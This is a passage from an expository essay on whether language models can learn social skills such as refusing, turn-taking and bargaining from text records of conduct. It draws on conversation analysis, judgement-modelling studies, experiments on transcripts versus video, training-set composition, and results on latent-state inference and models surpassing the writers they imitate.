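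The breath and the "well" at the start of the refusal delay the answer and also signal what it will be, since an acceptance would have come already. The compliment shows that she values the invitation, so the refusal will not sound like a rejection of the person who made it. "I don't think I can" is weaker than "no", and "this morning" limits the refusal to one occasion. By mentioning the advertisement, she attributes the refusal to circumstances and lets the other woman suggest the afternoon or offer to bring the coffee round.

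An analyst could read too much into a single example. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson checked for this by looking at what the other person does next, since a reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. For instance, when silence follows an invitation, the person who made it will often improve it or suggest another day before hearing any answer. She has treated the silence as the start of a refusal, so this interpretation is hers as well as the analyst's.

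This work shows that ordinary conduct follows detailed rules that outsiders can recover from records of it. It is less informative about differences in skill, because nearly every competent adult takes turns and declines invitations in roughly this way. It also does not show that all the rules are tacit, since the young women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups could describe much of how to refuse. But they would be unlikely to report the timing, which analysts found only by measuring pauses in recordings.

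### Fitting an equation to someone's decisions

Psychologists have also used statistics to recover skill from people's behaviour, through a technique called judgemental bootstrapping. A researcher takes a series of cases that someone has judged, lists the pieces of information (cues) available in each, and finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the person's judgements. The resulting equation can then judge new cases in that person's place.

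In one study of this kind, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, based on five cues about each. Each officer's equation was fitted only to that officer's predictions, not to the actual bankruptcies. Even so, the equations' predictions correlated slightly better with the real outcomes than the officers' own did, by an average of 0.03.

The reason is that people apply their own policies inconsistently. An officer who is tired or distracted may rate two nearly identical companies differently. An equation fitted to many of his judgements keeps the pattern that runs through them and drops most of the random variation. Researchers express this in the lens model equation, based on an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik:

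$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth. $R_e$ measures how well the cues can predict the truth, $G$ how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the best one, and $R_s$ how consistently the person applies that weighting. $C$ captures anything else the person gets right, for instance by noticing something that isn't on the researcher's list. If $C$ is zero, the person's accuracy is $G R_e R_s$. An equation that uses the person's weighting applies it with perfect consistency, so its $R_s$ is 1 and its accuracy is $G R_e$.

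*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Consistency averaged 0.80. On average, people's judgements correlated with the truth at 0.55, and equations fitted to those judgements correlated with it at 0.64.

The equations' advantage is smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 52 tasks and found that the equations did better than the people in 42. They left out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because people making real decisions rarely get it.

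| People judged by | Number of tasks | Average gain in correlation from using the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23, but the corrected estimate used only some of the studies, and Kaufmann and Wittmann warn against comparing it directly with the uncorrected one. The evidence therefore suggests that an equation usually does a little better than a novice and about as well as an expert. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) had also concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions".

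Even a tie with experts is notable, because the researchers used a simple method to extract the experts' policy from their decisions and didn't need to ask how they decided. The method also shows how a learner can outdo the person it imitates if that person's errors are random. But it copies consistent errors, so if an officer always gives too much weight to a company's size, the equation fitted to that officer's decisions will too.

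The technique requires a researcher to decide in advance what the cues are, which is a serious limitation for studying social skill. In most of these studies the judges worked from written profiles, which made this easy. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the unmodelled part, $C$, averaged 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests that people in the second group were using information the researchers had left out. Six experienced polygraph examiners, who judged from test charts whether people were lying, did slightly better than the equations fitted to their judgements. In a live negotiation, finding the cues is much of the skill. A seller has to notice that a buyer has accepted the free delivery and dropped the condition attached to it before she can weigh that fact.

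Bootstrapping is also better evidence that skill is recoverable than that it is tacit. Morris and colleagues used essentially the same technique to estimate weights from people's choices, and their participants could report most of what the estimates showed.

### Unstated or unstatable

A critic can accept all these findings and still object that people might be able to describe what they do if someone asked them properly. In that case, calling the skill tacit would mean only that nobody has asked them that way.

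This objection has good support. According to Uhlmann's summary in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in their review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that more reliable and valid measures of awareness reveal more awareness of influences that earlier researchers had considered unconscious. The findings of Morris and colleagues fit this pattern, and the essays in the negotiation experiment are the sort of loose measure that might miss what people know. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed with Newell and Shanks that research had not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", and objected only to the further conclusion that unconscious influences on decisions don't exist.

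To show that people cannot state a skill, researchers would have to ask specific questions soon after the event, pay people for accurate answers, and check whether a skilled person can explain her conduct better than an observer can. Nobody in this literature has done all of this for the social skills discussed here. The things people most plausibly cannot state are fine details of timing and the steps of heavily practised routines, because there may be nothing in short-term memory to report.

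Much of the argument for learning from traces holds despite this objection, because a language model can learn from descriptions only if somebody has written them. If sellers could explain how they respond to a low offer but have never written an explanation, records of their selling are the only texts that show the skill. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, and there may be an enormous amount of it.

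The objection does affect how useful traces are compared with the alternatives. If experts could state their skill on request, developers could interview them and train models on the answers, and would need traces only to save time. Testing models also becomes harder once analysts have recovered a rule from conduct and published it, as they have with turn-taking and refusals, because a model that follows the rule may have learned it from the textbook rather than from the traces.

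Ryle's chess example suggests that even complete descriptions might not be enough, since a reader also has to know when each maxim applies. The negotiation experiment is consistent with this, as the students who read the principles did not clearly benefit, but their list was only a page long. A fairer test would give one group the fullest written guidance that experts can produce under careful questioning, give another group transcripts of the same experts at work, and compare how well the two groups negotiate.

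## What written text keeps of an interaction and what it loses

That comparison would be fair only if the transcripts kept most of what made the experts good, and a popular claim about nonverbal meaning gives reason to doubt that they did. ROLSI, the blog of the journal *Research on Language and Social Interaction*, quotes a textbook in which Guerrero and Floyd (2006) report an estimate that 93% of the meaning in conversation is nonverbal, and call 60 to 65% conservative. If those figures are right, a transcript loses most of the meaning.

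The claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal goes back to Albert Mehrabian's experiments in the 1960s, which used contrived material, such as a single word spoken in a tone that contradicted it. Later psychologists have used recordings of real conversations. They give some people the whole recording and others only part of it, such as the sound or a typed transcript, and compare how well each group understands the speakers.

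### Removing the picture and the sound

The experiment most directly relevant to text is in Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*. They filmed pairs of students arguing for eight minutes about which films of the past ten years were most influential. Whoever got more of their own choices onto the final list won $2. Afterwards the students watched the recording, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. One wrote "Why am I doing this?" and another "beaten".

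Hall and Schmid Mast picked 16 of these moments, from six people, and cut an excerpt of about 28 seconds leading up to each. They asked 197 other students to infer what the person had been thinking or feeling. Some students had the full video, and others had only the sound, only a typed transcript or only the silent picture. Two coders gave each guess up to 2 points for how well it matched what the person had written, so the maximum score was 32.

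These are the averages for the 72 students who had the standard instruction, which was to infer both thoughts and feelings:

| What the students had | Average score out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Full video | 9.06 |
| Sound only | 8.86 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 |
| Silent video | 4.15 |
| Guesses shuffled among the excerpts | 1.89 |

The last row, from a sample of 17 students, shows roughly what someone could score without understanding anything. Allowing for that score, people who read the transcript did about three-fifths as well as people who saw and heard everything. Adding the voice to the words closed nearly all of the gap, so adding the picture as well made almost no difference. Hall and Schmid Mast conclude that words contributed most to accuracy, then voice, then sight.

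People did better on average with the transcript than with silent video, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other evidence in the study does support the transcript's advantage. The excerpts that people found easy to interpret in the full video were mostly the ones that other people found easy in the transcript. The correlation across the 16 excerpts was 0.90, compared with 0.33 for silent video.

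All the scores were low, averaging 6.87 out of 32 across the 197 students. Even students who had the full video got less than a third of the available points. Much of what a person thinks during an argument is apparently hidden from any stranger who watches it. A skilled negotiator faces the same limit when judging what the other side is thinking. Thoughts that nobody in the room could have seen therefore don't count as something the transcript lost.

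The design may also understate how much text keeps. Every excerpt stopped at the moment of the thought, so nobody could see what the person said next. A complete transcript includes that, and conversation analysts rely on it. On the other hand, the speakers wrote their notes while watching themselves on video. Hearing their own words again may have shaped what they reported, which would favour anyone who had the words. Hall and Schmid Mast think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

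Gesn and Ickes (1999) showed people videos of women discussing real problems in a simulated therapy session. For some viewers, they electronically filtered the speech so that the tone of voice was audible but the words were not intelligible. These viewers were only about a third as accurate as those who could understand the speech, according to Flykt, Hörlin and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Emotion Recognition and the Understanding of Others' Unspoken Thoughts and Feelings*. People who heard the ordinary sound without the picture did about as well as those who had both. Filtered speech is strange and frustrating to listen to, though, which may account for part of the drop.

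Both experiments asked people to describe a state of mind in words and scored the description against another description, so it may not be surprising that words helped. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, avoided this problem by using ratings. They filmed people talking about emotional events in their lives. The speakers then watched themselves and moved a marker along a scale to show how good or bad they had felt at each point. Other people rated the speakers' feelings in the same way while watching or listening, and their accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings. It averaged 0.47 with sound and picture, 0.31 with sound only and 0.21 with picture only.

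People again judged better from sound alone than from the picture alone, but here adding the picture to the sound helped a good deal. A face seems more useful for following how someone feels from moment to moment than for guessing what she is thinking. Zaki and colleagues had no transcript condition, so their result doesn't separate the words from the tone of voice. They summarise the two earlier studies as finding that words alone did about as well as words and picture together. That is true of the sound recordings in those studies but not of Hall and Schmid Mast's transcript, which did significantly worse than the full video.

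Text may lose unpleasant feelings in particular. In Zaki and colleagues' study, speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive used more emotional language than others when they talked about good experiences. When they talked about bad experiences, they differed mainly in having more intense facial expressions and gestures. The study had only 11 speakers and needs repeating, but if the result holds, a transcript is a better guide to a speaker's enthusiasm than to their distress.

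In five experiments, Michael Kraus (2017) found that people judged emotions more accurately from the voice alone than from voice and picture together. If so, removing a channel can sometimes help, perhaps because people then attend more closely to what remains. He measured accuracy by comparing one person's ratings with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* warns that scores of this kind can be high merely because both people favour the same part of the scale. That habit would raise scores in every condition, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between conditions, but it does make the general level of accuracy hard to interpret.

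The main counterexample is Archer and Akert (1977), in which a typed transcript did not improve people's accuracy. Their test showed unscripted scenes and asked factual questions about the people in them. In tests of this kind, a viewer may have to decide which of two people has authority over the other. Hall and Schmid Mast explain the difference by noting that the talk in these scenes doesn't help answer the question. A manager and her assistant chatting about the weekend have no reason to mention which of them is the manager, whereas two people arguing about films mostly say things related to their thoughts. Archer and Akert (1980) later found sight and sound about equally useful, so the advantage of sight isn't fixed even for questions about relationships.

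The best predictor of whether a transcript keeps something is therefore whether the participants had to say it to get anything done. In a negotiation, they have to state prices, conditions and reasons, but they don't have to say that they are bored or which member of a couple will make the decision. Some of this may still show in a long exchange, for instance when one partner keeps asking whether the other minds, but the evidence from short excerpts doesn't establish how much.

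### Knowing when to speak

Written text clearly loses the timing of speech. *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024) reports that speakers take over from one another after 200 milliseconds on average, so even a short delay is noticeable. An ordinary transcript leaves out the delay, and the woman who waited four-tenths of a second before declining dinner would seem to have answered at once.

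Whether other details survive depends on the transcriber. Bucholtz (2000) points out that transcribers decide what to include as well as how to write it down. A transcriber who wants a clean page might drop the laughing breath and the "well" that opened the refusal of coffee, which were the first signs that a refusal was coming.

Another part of timing is knowing when one could start to speak, and this seems to depend mostly on the words. In a 2006 experiment, listeners could still predict the end of a speaker's turn when the researchers flattened the pitch to a monotone. They did worse when they could hear the melody of the speech but not recognise the words. If people can find these openings from the words, a transcript should contain most of the information they need.

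Umair and colleagues tested whether language models can tell from text where a listener could respond. They took 55 long turns from recorded conversations between students and played them to 118 listeners, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a response was possible. A gap between two words counted as an opening if more than 30% of the listeners responded there. The researchers then showed several language models the same turns as text, one word at a time, and asked after each word whether a listener could now respond. GPT-4o did best, but only about one in seven of the openings it marked was real, and it found only about one in six of the real ones.

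The comparison was not quite fair, because the listeners had heard the voices and the models had only the words. The low threshold also shows that listeners often disagreed with one another. Still, the score is much lower than the 2006 experiment would suggest.

*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings with a revised definition of an opening, which picked out 842 of the 5,195 possible positions. It scored each method by combining the share of its marked openings that were real with the share of real openings the method found, giving more weight to the first because interrupting someone is usually worse than missing a chance to speak. A program that marked every position would score about 0.19. Six models asked directly, with various instructions, scored at most 0.22, and even showing them the speaker's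 next words did not reliably help. Further training on labelled examples raised one of the models to 0.27 at best.

Umair and de Ruiter then stopped asking the model about openings. After each word, they had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, continue the speaker's turn in 25 different ways, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning:

$$U = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{u=1}^{K}\log\sum_{v=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{S_{uv}}{\tau}\right)$$

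Here $K$ is the number of continuations, $S_{uv}$ is the similarity in meaning between continuations $u$ and $v$, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest pairs count. $U$ is low when the continuations all mean much the same thing and higher when their meanings differ. A simple rule marks an opening wherever $U$ rises or falls much more sharply than it has over the preceding words.

Suppose a seller says "I could come down to". Nearly every plausible continuation is a price. Once he has said "245", the next words are harder to predict, because he might go on to discuss delivery, payment or the condition of the set, or say nothing more. This is also a point where the buyer could reply.

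This method scored 0.545 on average over 2,304 combinations of settings, and Umair and de Ruiter did not select the best-performing ones. Two continuations per word worked almost as well as 25. When they applied the same rule to the model's uncertainty about the next token, the score was only 0.32, so the spread of meanings contained information missing from next-token uncertainty.

So much of the information about openings is in the words, and a model trained on text has learned enough to reveal it, even though models of the same generation couldn't produce it when prompted directly. The evidence is limited to 55 turns by American students. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might do better with direct prompts.

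The study also exposes a problem with records of any kind. A transcript shows a change of speaker when a listener takes an opening to speak, but it doesn't mark the openings she lets pass. In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) had trained a language model to predict changes of speaker by marking each change with a special token in written and spoken dialogues. Umair and de Ruiter point out that a model trained this way learns only from the openings that somebody took.

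Much social skill consists of not doing something, such as not mentioning that another buyer is interested, or not answering an insult. A single record can't show that a person saw the chance and let it go. Many records together can show this to some extent, because other people in similar positions will have taken the chance. Umair and colleagues did much the same thing by playing each turn to about 59 listeners and adding up their responses. Comparing records only works for situations that recur often in similar form, as low offers on used goods do but most family quarrels don't.

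### Exchanges that took place in writing

Everything above concerns speech later turned into text. In email, chat and forum disputes, the participants themselves had only the text, so the record isn't missing any tone of voice. The television seller never heard the buyer, who must have moved him from $275 to $225 through the messages, perhaps helped by how quickly they came. Emails and chat logs usually keep the time of each message too, although anyone preparing them as training text may strip it out.

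For this reason, typed exchanges are much better evidence of social skill than transcripts of speech, and the two-fifths loss in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment doesn't apply to them. But people adapt to the medium. Someone who can't soften a refusal with her voice has to do it with words, so a learner could become good at typed refusals and still know little about refusing in person.

Typed records also leave things out, including private information such as the buyer's $192 target. The seller didn't know the target either, so a reader of the record is at a disadvantage only relative to the buyer. A buyer who hopes to pay $192 and one who would happily pay $250 might both open at $150, so a reader can't learn how a target should affect an opening offer without knowing each buyer's target. For the same reason, a lie that nobody discovers looks like a true statement in the record.

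Written text also leaves out side conversations. A seller may ring his wife before answering an offer, and forum moderators may agree in a private channel to close a thread. At work, an email that begins "as discussed" may record only the last step of a negotiation held in a corridor. The exchange then looks much easier than it was, because the difficult part happened elsewhere. The television sale is unusually complete, since the buyer and seller were strangers with no other way of reaching each other. Most email is between people who already know each other and expect to meet again.

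Records also tend to stop before the outcome. A thread in which two people agree on a price rarely shows whether the buyer turned up, and an email in which the sender wins an argument doesn't show whether they lost an ally by it. Without outcomes, records show what people usually do but not how well it works. Some outcomes appear, such as the agreed price in a negotiation or an apology later in a thread. Those that take months to emerge, like a reputation for being difficult, are mostly recorded elsewhere, if at all.

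Most interactions leave no public record, and those that do are not a fair sample. A mishandled dispute can run to hundreds of posts, so it leaves far more to read than a dispute prevented by one tactful message. Skilled negotiators often work under confidentiality. The best-known public collection of business email came from the American energy company Enron, and it became available only because a federal regulator released it while investigating the company after its collapse. A learner who relied on public text would therefore see much more conflict between strangers than colleagues quietly working well together.

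Researchers could measure how much these omissions matter by adapting the channel experiments to typed exchanges. Participants would note their thoughts during a chat, and then their partner and a stranger who had only the log would each guess those thoughts. If the partner did no better than the stranger, the log would contain nearly everything the partner used. Any advantage the partner had would show how much their guesses relied on shared history and conversations outside the log.

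### What reaches the training text

A model can only learn from records its developers include. In Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in* (2024), Umair and his colleagues blame the models' poor timing on a lack of transcribed conversation in their training text. Umair suggests that training on much more natural speech might overcome the problem, but says recordings and transcripts are far scarcer than written material. They give no figures, and their later success with Llama suggests that a shortage of transcripts was not the whole explanation.

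Some openly documented training sets do allow a rough count. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, contains about 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Its documentation gives the weight of each source in training, and these are the ones closest to dialogue:

| Source | What it contains | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers, mostly technical | 5.1% |
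| OpenSubtitles | Film and television dialogue | 1.6% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Live typed chat among software users | 0.9% |
| EuroParl | Proceedings of the European Parliament | 0.7% |
| Hacker News | Comment threads | 0.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | Speech from videos | 0.6% |
| Enron emails | Business correspondence | 0.1% |

Only some of this text records people interacting. Film dialogue is what scriptwriters imagine people would say, and parliamentary speeches mostly follow a prepared text. The clearest behavioural traces are the chat logs, comment threads and business emails, which together make up about 1.6% of The Pile. That is a minimum, because The Pile also contains a large amount of general web text, including forum threads that nobody has counted separately. The share is small, but the Ubuntu chat logs alone amount to about 5.5 gibibytes, or hundreds of millions of words, although most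 of them are about fixing computers.

Dolma, a newer set of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, takes roughly 3% of its tokens from the discussion site Reddit. But its builders stored each post and each comment as a separate document, because models trained this way did better in their tests than models trained on whole threads. They also discarded comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes.

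These choices make sense for a model meant to answer questions, but they remove much of what would be useful for learning social skill. A reply without the message it answers doesn't show how one person responded to another. Every message in the television sale would probably have been too short to keep. Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they treat conversations the same way. If they do, their models could learn more from the same source if threads were kept whole.

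## What next-token training can learn from conduct

The third premise is that if a developer keeps the threads whole, next-token training will pick up some of the skill they contain. Simple mathematics gives a reason to expect this and also shows where it should fail.

### Why hidden causes matter for prediction

What someone writes next usually depends on facts that the text so far doesn't state. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A reader who has forgotten the setting and sees only the last few words might think "three course menu" is a likely continuation. The paper therefore treats each document as having a hidden context that affects the probability of every word in it. The hidden context can also be a fact about the writer, such as how badly a seller needs the money.

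Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ a possible next token and $z$ a latent state. Then

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(x\mid z,c)\,p(z\mid c)$$

Here $p(z\mid c)$ is the probability of latent state $z$ given the text so far, $c$, and $p(x\mid z,c)$ is the probability that a writer in that state would produce $x$. To forecast a seller's reply, one can list the kinds of seller who might have written the earlier messages, predict what each kind would say, and average the predictions, weighting each by how likely that kind of seller is.

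Training penalises a network according to the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty, called the loss, is one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. So if a latent state affects what people write, and the earlier text contains evidence about that state, a network that uses the evidence will have a lower loss than one that ignores it, even if nobody has labelled the state.

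*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows that a network trained on text can infer what type of author wrote an article and use that inference in its own writing. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which some authors believed one set of statements, some another, and the rest both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single unnamed author. By the fifth token of an article, he could read the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he set that activity to its average for the first type of author, 89% of the articles the network wrote fitted that type.

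Andreas also describes a case with real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. They found a single unit whose activity showed with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. They could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value.

Inferring someone's state of mind can take more skill than being in that state. A seller who is bluffing knows that she is, but anyone predicting her next message has to work it out. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues from cases like this that next-token training can reward more ability than humans have. An actress who could predict exactly which mistakes you would make could play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you. He adds that a network has to predict on the fly some text that took people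 hours to write. An email drafted over a morning would be an example.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and a commenter on his essay rightly pointed out that we can infer little from it about how well any particular network will perform. A good predictor also may not act well, so the fourth premise needs its own test.

### A seller who may be bluffing

An invented example shows how strong the training signal might be. Half of all sellers are firm and half are bluffing. A firm seller says "I have another buyer" with probability 0.2, and a bluffing seller with probability 0.1. When the buyer pushes back, a firm seller holds the price with probability 0.9, and a bluffing seller with probability 0.4. A network that ignores the phrase should forecast a 0.65 probability that the seller will hold, the average of 0.9 and 0.4.

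If the seller has used the phrase, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{firm}\mid\text{phrase})=\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and the forecast becomes

$$p(\text{holds}\mid\text{phrase})=\frac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\frac{1}{3}\times 0.4\approx 0.733$$

The average saving in loss on that prediction is

$$0.733\log_2\frac{0.733}{0.65}+0.267\log_2\frac{0.267}{0.35}\approx 0.023\ \text{bits}$$

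The phrase improves prediction, but only slightly. The network that ignores it has an average loss of about 0.93 bits per sale. When a seller uses the phrase, taking it into account reduces that loss by only a fortieth. Sellers use it in only 15% of sales, so the reduction falls to about 0.004 bits when averaged over all sales, including those in which the phrase's absence is slight evidence of bluffing. Knowing for certain which sellers were firm would reduce the loss by about 0.21 bits.

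Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, however. If a seller gives five independent signs, each twice as likely to come from a firm seller as from one who isn't, the odds that she is firm rise from even to 32 to 1. The forecast rises to 0.88 and the saving to about 0.21 bits. A network should therefore learn much more about latent states from a long exchange than from a short one, if it can combine many weak signs.

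The network could also make these gains in prediction without representing firmness, by learning only that sellers who mention another buyer tend to hold the price. But the number of separate associations grows quickly as signs and consequences multiply. Linking ten signs of firmness directly to ten later choices takes a hundred associations, whereas linking the signs and choices through one internal estimate of firmness takes twenty. Limited capacity therefore somewhat favors forming the estimate.

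There is some evidence that language models reuse representations of mental states in this way. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 openly available models on reasoning about other people's minds and on understanding what speakers imply. Scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's scores on reasoning about minds also predicted its understanding of implied meaning better than its scores on general language tests did. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who also experimented on the models' internal units, call their evidence suggestive. General reasoning ability might account for part of the correlation, because the language tests measured mainly grammar and simple inference.

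### Causes that leave no mark

If firm and bluffing sellers wrote exactly the same messages, $p(x\mid z,c)$ would be the same for both. The odds would stay at 50:50 however long the exchange went on, and more training text wouldn't help. Most cases are less extreme, but accuracy still has a ceiling. The best possible guess about the seller's type, based only on whether she used the phrase, will be right 55% of the time.

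Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a general ceiling of this kind. They consider a speaker who intends a meaning $M$ in a context $C$ and produces an utterance $U$. If a listener sees only the utterance, the probability $p$ of recovering the exact meaning satisfies

$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log_2(N-1)}$$

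Here $N$ is the number of possible meanings, which must be more than two. $H(M\mid U,C)$ is the uncertainty left even for someone who knows the context, $I(M;C\mid U)$ is the uncertainty that only the context can remove, and $H_2(p)$ is a correction of at most one bit. The bound applies to any system, including a perfect learner with unlimited text.

One test of the bound used 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun if the listener can supply it, and they did so in a fifth of these lines. The bound on accuracy in recovering the pronoun from the line alone was about 93%. A crude rule that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Predictions from the internal activity of six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, were little better. A second test used a game in which players described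 one of three colour chips to a partner. "Darkish red" may be enough to pick out a chip when the other two are in view, but it gives only a rough idea of the colour to someone who can't see the chips. The models stayed below the bound here too.

These experiments understate how much can be learned from conduct in text, because each model received only one line or message at a time. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model usually has access to it during training. The bound still holds if $U$ stands for a whole transcript, but the loss then depends on how much context the participants shared outside the transcript, which is usually far less for strangers than for colleagues.

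Developers can sometimes add the missing cause of a person's conduct to the training text. Andreas suggests that even a few documents labelled with the author's beliefs and goals might help a network infer them in unlabelled documents. The Craigslist dialogues would suit this because the researchers know every buyer's private target price and could print it above the transcript. A network trained on enough of these transcripts could learn how a target shapes an opening offer, and perhaps apply this to sales with no printed target.

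### Different skills that produce the same text

Two sellers might respond to low offers in different ways. One judges from the buyer's wording how much more the buyer will pay, while the other always lowers the price by about a tenth. If nearly all the buyers on record behave alike, the two sellers will write much the same messages. Their messages will differ only when a buyer is unusual, so training a network on these records does little to favor the first method over the second.

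*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls a summary of the earlier text "predictive sufficient" if it alone is enough to compute the correct probabilities for the next token. A network that has such a summary can't lower its loss by keeping more information about the earlier text. For example, in an artificial language where each word depends only on the word before, the previous word is all a network needs, whatever the speakers may have been thinking.

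Something similar seems to have happened with the false-belief test, a well-known psychological test in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. If the first character didn't see the move, she should still believe the object is where she left it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on 192 versions of the test. Some versions asked where the character "thinks" the object is, and others asked where she goes to get it. The word "thinks" made the models more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when she had seen it.

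Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word. Writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief may be false and "knows" when it is true. A network that associates "thinks" with mistaken beliefs will often predict correctly without tracking what the character saw. The test separates the two methods by including characters who saw the move. The researchers also examined successive training stages of one model, OLMo 2, and found that the effect had already appeared during next-token training.

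They don't conclude that the models lack any ability to reason about beliefs, because the learned association could be interfering with that reasoning. They also cite work by Trott and colleagues in which people showed a similar effect. Whether or not the models have this ability, they may score well on ordinary text by using a method that fails in unusual cases.

The usual remedy is more varied text. In a large enough collection, some buyers will be unusual, and the careful seller's messages to them will differ from the rigid seller's. But if such buyers turn up once in a thousand sales, learning the better method reduces prediction loss by only about a thousandth as much as it would if all buyers were like them. This is a serious problem for social skill, because much of an expert's value lies in handling rare and awkward situations.

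### Imitating the average writer

A network that learned everything in the text would still write like the people who wrote it, and most of them are not experts. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version of this. If each of several experts is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour, so it performs at their average level and can't beat the best of them.

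The latent-state formula suggests a way round this. Skill is a latent state, so earlier text that looks like the work of a skilled writer should make skilled continuations more probable. Andreas discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models answered questions that people often get wrong, using prompts that didn't contain the answers. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt gave truthful examples and attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

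This may work less well for bargaining. People who write "as an expert negotiator" are usually giving advice, advertising a course or writing fiction, whereas expert negotiators in real transcripts are seldom identified as experts. When prompted for an expert, the model may therefore draw on descriptions of expertise rather than examples of it. Starting the prompt with several moves by a skilled negotiator avoids this, but someone has to find those moves first.

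Another workaround is to change how the model picks its output. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on chess games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves with the result. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, a second up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. At a sampling temperature of 1, a network picks each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of about 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

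Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often a good one. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a great deal. Better players' moves vary less, which would explain why the third network did not improve on them. The networks had only 50 million parameters and chess is a narrow domain, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. The same mechanism let equations fitted to loan officers' predictions do slightly better than the officers.

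In bargaining, a majority vote would remove one-off lapses, such as a careless insult, but keep any mistake that most people make. If most sellers give in too early, the most likely reply to a low offer is to give in too early, and a lower temperature will make the model do so more consistently. Always choosing the most likely move also makes a bargainer predictable, which is a bigger problem for a seller whose bluffs have to be believed than for a chess network.

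Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied a case where majority voting fails but a model can still beat its sources. They had simulated experts write paragraphs of invented facts and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the results. When the experts' errors were independent, 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts were enough to train a model that answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, the model can still do well if they mostly write about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

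$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well $a$ does in situation $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In other words, whoever is better at something has to supply more of the text about it.

It is plausible that skilled people do more of the writing in law, where lawyers write much of the text. This is probably also true of some other professional work, such as supplier contracts, where trained buyers write most of the emails. It is doubtful for social life, because everybody haggles, refuses and quarrels whether or not they are good at it. In forum disputes the reverse may even be true, since the people who handle them worst often post the most. Abreu and colleagues' experiments tested factual knowledge, so they don't show how far a model can learn good conduct by combining the writing of people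 who are each good at part of it.

### Models trained only on conduct

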